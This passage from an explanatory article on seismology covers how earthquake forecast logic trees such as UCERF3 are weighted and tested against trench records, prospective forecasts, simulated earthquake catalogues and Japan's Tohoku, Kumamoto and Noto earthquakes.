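For the hypothetical pair, each earthquake multiplies the odds on the first model by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each quiet window multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. If the first model is right, about half the windows will contain an earthquake, so the odds typically grow by a factor of 1.56 every two windows. Reaching a weight of 0.95 would take about 13 windows, or 400 years.

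Pooling many faults tests the weights faster. If the same two models cover 20 faults and ten of them break within 30 years, the first model's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.99. If only four break, it falls to 0.02. If seven break, it barely changes, rising to 0.58.

This speed assumes that the same model is right on every fault and that, given the model, each fault breaks independently of the rest. If the 20 faults instead behave as five independent groups, a typical 30 years would raise the weight on a correct first model to only about 0.75.

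### California's quiet century

California's trench sites provide a pooled test. Eight large earthquakes broke the ground along the San Andreas, San Jacinto and Hayward faults between 1800 and 1918, and none that large has since, according to Terra Daily's *California's current earthquake hiatus is an unlikely pause*.

*The Current Unlikely Earthquake Hiatus at California’s Transform Boundary Paleoseismic Sites* (2019), a conference abstract, gives average intervals of 100 to 220 years between earthquakes at 16 trench sites. One long rupture can break several sites, so treating them as independent counts some earthquakes more than once and makes a quiet century seem far too unlikely. With an interval of 150 years at every site, the Poisson chance of a quiet century at all 16 would be exp(−16 × 100/150), or about 1 in 40,000. Biasi and Scharer (2019), in *The current unlikely earthquake hiatus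 at California’s transform boundary paleoseismic sites*, removed most of this duplication and got about 0.3 percent.

In a Poisson model, a 0.3 percent chance of a quiet century corresponds to nearly six expected earthquakes a century. Terra Daily gives three to four, which would raise that chance to 2 to 5 percent. The gap is unlikely either way, but a 5 percent event is much easier to attribute to luck.

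The gap does not clearly favour either Poisson or BPT. For a fault with a mean interval of 150 years that broke just before the quiet century began, BPT with an aperiodicity of 0.5 gives a 0.73 chance of 100 quiet years, compared with 0.51 for Poisson. But for the Coachella section, which had already been quiet for more than two centuries by 1918, BPT gives about 0.27 and Poisson 0.55.

The geophysicist David Jackson suggested in 2014 that geologists might have counted too many past earthquakes in the trenches, as Eos reported. If so, the error is in data that every UCERF3 branch has to fit. The 2023 forecast could partly compensate by putting more weight on the branches that fit the trench data less closely. However, McPhillips, a researcher quoted in Temblor's *Some California faults may have longer recurrence intervals than thought*, thinks that doubtful and missed earthquakes probably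 matter little in many applications.

The other possibility is that something links the faults. In *Physical models for the California transform fault system rupture hiatus*, Biasi and Scharer (2022) suggest that slow flow beneath the plates might make the faults break in pulses. They compare this with the North Anatolian fault in Turkey, where ruptures moved from east to west during the 20th century. UCERF3 has no branch for pulses like these. Field and colleagues list "super cycles", in which active and quiet periods alternate over many earthquakes, among the processes they did not try to model. Unless the quiet century is due to luck or a counting error, it is evidence that the UCERF3 logic tree is missing a branch.

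### When a better fit misleads

Forecasters could test the weights against data they already have instead of waiting for earthquakes. Each inversion in the 2023 forecast has a measure of how well it fits the slip rates, trench records and other constraints, and in principle forecasters could use Bayes' rule to calculate new weights from these misfits. Field and colleagues decided against this because, as noted earlier, branches with many small earthquakes can fit errors in the slip rates.

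Suppose a fault has four sections that all slip at 20 millimetres a year, but measurement errors make the rates look like 18, 22, 19 and 21. A model in which the whole fault always breaks together has to give every section the same rate, so it misses the measurements by 1 or 2 millimetres a year. A model with many small ruptures can match all four exactly. If each measurement has a standard error of 2 millimetres a year, fitting the errors alone makes the small-rupture model 3.5 times as likely as the whole-fault model and raises its weight from 0.50 to 0.78. With 40 such sections, its weight would be almost 1.

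The problem is worse in the 2023 forecast because the developers capped the uncertainty on each slip rate at 10 percent, which makes the inversion fit the rates more closely than the original uncertainties justify. A full Bayesian calculation would penalise the small-rupture model for all the other patterns it could have fitted, but that requires averaging over many solutions instead of scoring one that fits well.

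Comparisons with data can still expose problems. Two trench sites on the Wasatch fault in Utah, Alpine and Corner Canyon, remain outside their 95 percent bounds even on the branch that favours trench data, so changing that branch's weight cannot fix the mismatch. Either the trench records and slip rates are incompatible, or both are right and the model cannot accommodate them.

The developers also compared the forecast with earthquakes of M 6 and above, because they had estimated the regional total mainly from smaller ones. In the western states, the observed rate is below the average forecast up to M 7.5, but well within the uncertainty. This is reassuring about the total, but there are too few large earthquakes to tell which branches deserve more weight. Field and colleagues suggest another check, not yet tried, on branches where the mapped faults account for most of the regional total.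 These branches leave few earthquakes for the areas between the faults, and a clear conflict with the record there could justify giving those branches less weight.

### Scoring forecasts made in advance

In a prospective test, forecasters submit their models and freeze them before the test earthquakes happen, so the models cannot be fitted to noise in those earthquakes. The usual score is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the outcome. In the first example, an earthquake would give the two models scores of ln 0.5 = −0.69 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. The difference, 0.92, is the logarithm of 2.5, the ratio of the two probabilities, so weights based on this score can reproduce Bayes' rule exactly.

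Such weights become extreme when there are many earthquakes. If one model gains 0.02 in log-likelihood per earthquake over another, 500 earthquakes make it about 22,000 times as likely. That ratio is correct if one of the two models is true, but not if both are rough approximations. Marzocchi and colleagues allow weights to combine expert opinion with forecasting performance.

Two projects have run most of the formal tests: Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM), which began in California, and its successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). According to *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards*, the projects have found that forecasting models are becoming more skilful and reliable, but most of the earthquakes in the tests are fairly small.

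One CSEP experiment tested next-day forecasts of earthquakes of M 3.95 and above in California from August 2007 to August 2018. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* reports that only two models, ETAS-PPE-M2.95 and STEPJAVA, forecast a total consistent with the number observed. But this comparison of totals is too strict, because it assumes that the number of earthquakes follows a Poisson distribution. If a model forecasts 100 earthquakes, the test accepts a total of roughly 80 to 120. Earthquakes cluster, so a single large aftershock sequence can push the total well outside that range even if the model's long-term rate is right.

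UCERF3 forecasts only about two earthquakes of M 6.7 or more in California in 11 years, so an 11-year test cannot score its main product, the forecast of large earthquakes. Using scores from small earthquakes to weight forecasts of large ones makes sense only if large earthquakes are small ones that kept growing, and seismologists disagree about that.

These projects can test one choice in UCERF3, the map of earthquakes off the known faults, where finer smoothing has done better. Scores from moderate earthquakes are reasonable evidence about this map because it also forecasts moderate earthquakes. They have little bearing on elastic rebound or on how far ruptures can jump.

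### Testing the whole tree

A forecaster can also test whether the data are consistent with the tree as a whole, using a method that Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan published in 2014. The forecaster first chooses an "experimental concept", a set of observations they are willing to treat as interchangeable, such as whether a site shakes above some level in each of 100 years. The weighted branches give a probability distribution for the unknown true frequency in that set. The test's hypothesis is that the true frequency could have come from that distribution. Marzocchi and Jordan call a failure an "ontological error", meaning that reality lies outside what the forecast allows for.

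Suppose three branches give a yearly chance of moderate shaking of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, with weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The weighted mean is 0.1125. The site then has moderate shaking in 20 of 100 years.

| Years with shaking, out of 100 | Chance of at least that many, using only the mean | Chance of at least that many, using all three branches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Less than 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 40 | Almost 0 | About 1 in a million |

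A test of only the mean would reject the forecast after 20 years of shaking, although one of its branches gave exactly the right frequency. Marzocchi and colleagues warn that hazard studies have often used this test and may have rejected reliable models as a result. With 40 years of shaking, the whole tree fails because even the highest branch cannot explain the result.

When a logic tree as a whole fails a test, testing each branch separately helps show what to repair. If one branch passes, its weight was probably too low. If none passes, the tree is missing a branch. Tests of forecasts for strong shaking at a single site are also limited by a shortage of data.

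### UCERF3 against a simulated California

One way around the shortage is to simulate the earthquakes. In *Assimilation of deterministic multicycle earthquake simulations into probabilistic rupture forecasts*, Vazquez and Jordan (2025) applied the ensemble test to UCERF3's long-term rates, using about a million years of earthquakes simulated by a program called RSQSim. The program calculates how friction holds each patch of fault, how the plates load it and how a slipping patch changes the stress on others. It used UCERF3's faults and slip rates, and an earlier study had found that the resulting maps of shaking closely resembled UCERF3's.

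Vazquez and Jordan matched each simulated earthquake to the most similar UCERF3 rupture, then compared the number of earthquakes with the range of rates across 720 branches.

Even a million years is too short to test most individual ruptures. Under UCERF3, fewer than 5 percent of ruptures of M 6.7 and above are expected to happen at least once in that time. Of these 11,473 ruptures, 6 percent failed the test at the 5 percent significance level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

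The test is stronger for fault subsections, because many ruptures pass through each one. Of 2,606 subsections, 643 failed at the 5 percent level, compared with about 130 expected by chance. On roughly 70 percent of them, the simulator produced fewer earthquakes than UCERF3. The true number of disagreements is probably higher, since only 38 percent of the tests had at least a 50 percent chance of detecting a rate twice as high as UCERF3's.

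Many failures come from slip rates. On the creeping section of the San Andreas fault, where much of the movement causes no earthquakes, UCERF3's inversions gave about twice the target slip rate. The simulator stayed closer to the target and produced fewer earthquakes. Other failures seem to come from the physics. The two models have similar slip rates on the Hayward and Calaveras faults, but large earthquakes are rarer there in the simulation. Large earthquakes are more frequent in the simulation near the junction of the San Andreas and Garlock faults. The largest simulated earthquake was M 8.1, whereas UCERF3 forecasts one of M 8.3 or more at least every 10,000 years.

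The smooth curves that Vazquez and Jordan fit to the branches also give a simple formula for updating UCERF3's rates. If m is the number of simulated earthquakes on a subsection in T million years, the new mean rate is

(m + a) / (T + b)

where a and b describe the spread of the branches. Suppose UCERF3 gives a subsection 500 earthquakes per million years, with a standard deviation of half that. Then a is 4 and b is 0.008, so the whole logic tree counts for as much as 8,000 years of earthquakes. If the simulation produced 250, the updated rate would be 252, almost the simulator's own figure.

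Vazquez and Jordan stress that the simulation is not a record of real earthquakes in California, and that the comparison does not show how UCERF3 performs in the real world. RSQSim leaves out seismic waves, slow flow in deeper rock and earthquakes off the mapped faults. It also lets ruptures reach a depth of 18 kilometres, compared with an average of 13 in UCERF3. The two models are also not fully independent, because UCERF3's developers used RSQSim to help decide which ruptures were plausible.

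The comparison is therefore not evidence against any weight or the set of branches, but it does show where to look for a problem, such as in the inversion's handling of the creeping section. Vazquez and Jordan are also preparing to test individual branches against all subsections at once, which would show whether some branches match the simulation better than others.

### Three earthquakes in Japan

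Japan has had several damaging earthquakes since it first published its national hazard maps in 2005. These earthquakes differ in what they show about the forecasts, though critics often list them together as failures.

The Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011 is the clearest case of a missing branch. The Committee had given a 99 percent probability to an earthquake of about M 7.5 off Miyagi, or about M 8 if it also broke the neighbouring zone near the trench. The actual earthquake was M 9.0 and released more than 30 times the energy of an M 8 earthquake. Geologists had already found sand left by a great tsunami in 869, but no published scenario used this evidence. The Committee was preparing an update that took it into account.

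The Kumamoto earthquake of April 2016, M 7.3 on Japan's own scale, broke part of the Futagawa fault zone. The Committee had given that section a 30-year probability of almost 0 to 0.9 percent. Japan's original survey covered 98 major faults. If each had a 1 percent chance of breaking in 30 years, the chance that at least one would break is 1 − 0.99⁹⁸, or 0.63. The forecasts therefore imply that an earthquake on some low-probability fault is likely, so Kumamoto alone is not evidence against any of the weights or the set of branches. It does favour the upper end of the Committee's range for that section, but the earthquake has also reset the time since the fault last broke, which the forecast depends on.

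The Noto earthquake of 1 January 2024, M 7.6 on the same scale, is more like the Tohoku case. It broke faults off the north coast of the Noto peninsula that the Committee had not finished assessing, although another government panel had already modelled a large earthquake there for tsunami planning. The hazard maps include earthquakes on unidentified faults, so they allowed for strong shaking on the peninsula, but they put its probability below 3 percent across most of the area. The main error was omitting the offshore faults as a specific source. The long-term method also made no use of the earthquake swarm that had been active in the area since 2020.

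### Why no weight can replace a missing branch

If every branch gives an M 9 earthquake off Tohoku a probability of zero, the weighted average is also zero, whatever the weights. Updating the weights with Bayes' rule does not change this, because a model that is not on the tree has a weight of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood.

Giving a model a small weight is very different from leaving it out. Suppose forecasters had given a weight of 0.05 to a model that included an M 9 earthquake every 600 years. The average 30-year probability would have been only 0.05 × 0.049, or about 0.2 percent. But officials would have had a scenario to plan for, and the earthquake would have raised that model's weight to 1 at once.

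Reserving some weight for a model nobody has thought of, as in the earlier example, would not help an engineer, because that branch would give no earthquake magnitudes or locations.

The seismologists Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu argued in 2012 that hazard maps fail too often for bad luck to be the whole explanation. They cited Tohoku, the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, all of which struck places that maps had shown as relatively safe. They wanted mapmakers to state the uncertainties more clearly and to test each map against simple alternatives, such as one that spreads the hazard evenly across a region.

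Hazard modellers reply that shaking should sometimes exceed the levels on a probabilistic map. Suppose a single fault threatens a region and has a 10 percent chance of breaking in 50 years, and that its earthquake would exceed the mapped shaking everywhere. There is then a 90 percent chance that no site exceeds the mapped level in that period, and a 10 percent chance that every site does. The map is correct in either case, although it would look badly wrong after the earthquake.

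*Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* uses simulated earthquake histories to show that the standard hazard mapping method works as it should when its assumptions are right, but that the share of sites where shaking exceeds the mapped level varies widely by chance. Because each area has only one real history, it is hard to tell a biased map from an unlucky one, although this is easier in large or very active areas.

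Chance is a convincing explanation for the Kumamoto earthquake, but not for Tohoku, because the forecast had excluded an earthquake like that. Also, if modellers can attribute every surprise to chance, nobody can ever show that a map is wrong.

Forecasters have responded to surprises by adding branches. In their account of the 2023 forecast, Field and colleagues say that uncertainties still grow with each new model and conclude that nobody has fully quantified them yet. They call testing "of paramount importance" and think physics-based simulators may be the best hope for settling questions such as how often ruptures join several faults.

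### Measuring the distance to reality

Zaccagnino and Sornette (2026) argue in *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that adding more models of the same type does not solve the problem. The spread of a logic tree measures how far its models are from one another, not how far they are from the truth. If all the models leave out the same physics, they can agree closely and still all be wrong.

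Their alternative is to grade each model from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

- how well it forecasts large earthquakes
- whether its earthquakes release about as much strain as satellite measurements show building up, and in the same places
- whether it reproduces the way real earthquakes cluster

The "Model Adequacy Distance" combines the amounts by which a model falls short of a perfect score. Another formula converts this distance into a "trust" value, which is the model's weight.

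The result depends on how the analyst combines the grades. A model with grades of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a distance of 0.33 if the analyst averages the shortfalls from 1, and 0.70 if only the largest shortfall counts. With the settings that Zaccagnino and Sornette use, the trust value is 0.53 with averaging and 0.33 with only the largest shortfall. They recommend trying several ways of combining the grades.

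They tested only the first criterion, on six formulas for how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur in Southern California. They fitted the formulas to earthquakes from 1981 to 2009 and scored them on earthquakes from 2010 to 2025. The score weights each earthquake by its seismic moment, which measures its physical size and rises about 32-fold with each magnitude unit.

| Formula | Trust, whole region | Trust, 144 separate cells |
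|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg–Richter (the baseline) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Tapered, so that the largest earthquakes are rarer | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Two slopes, steeper for large earthquakes | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Two slopes plus extra very large earthquakes | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The last formula went from worst of the six to best when Zaccagnino and Sornette divided the region into cells. They explain that it works on major faults that produce unusually large earthquakes and fits noise elsewhere. That may be right, but its weight can change from 0.06 to 1.00 with the size of the cells, so it is not yet a safe basis for a forecast.

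Weighting by moment focuses the score on damaging earthquakes, but it also leaves less evidence for ranking the models. The M 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019 counts as much as a thousand earthquakes of M 5.1, so the ranking can depend largely on one or two events. Tests on a single fault have the same problem, because they also compare models using only a few earthquakes.

The trust values are also grades, not probabilities. The six for the whole region add up to about 3.5, and the published formula uses them as weights without dividing by the total. Rescaling them so that they add up to 1 is easy, but it would not answer Scherbaum and Kuehn's objection to grading each model on its own merits.

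Zaccagnino and Sornette also propose widening each model's forecast to allow for its past errors, especially on large earthquakes. This would help when a model underestimates the rate of large earthquakes. But the correction multiplies the model's own rate, so it cannot raise a rate of zero, and it could not have added the M 9 earthquake off Tohoku to a forecast that had left it out.
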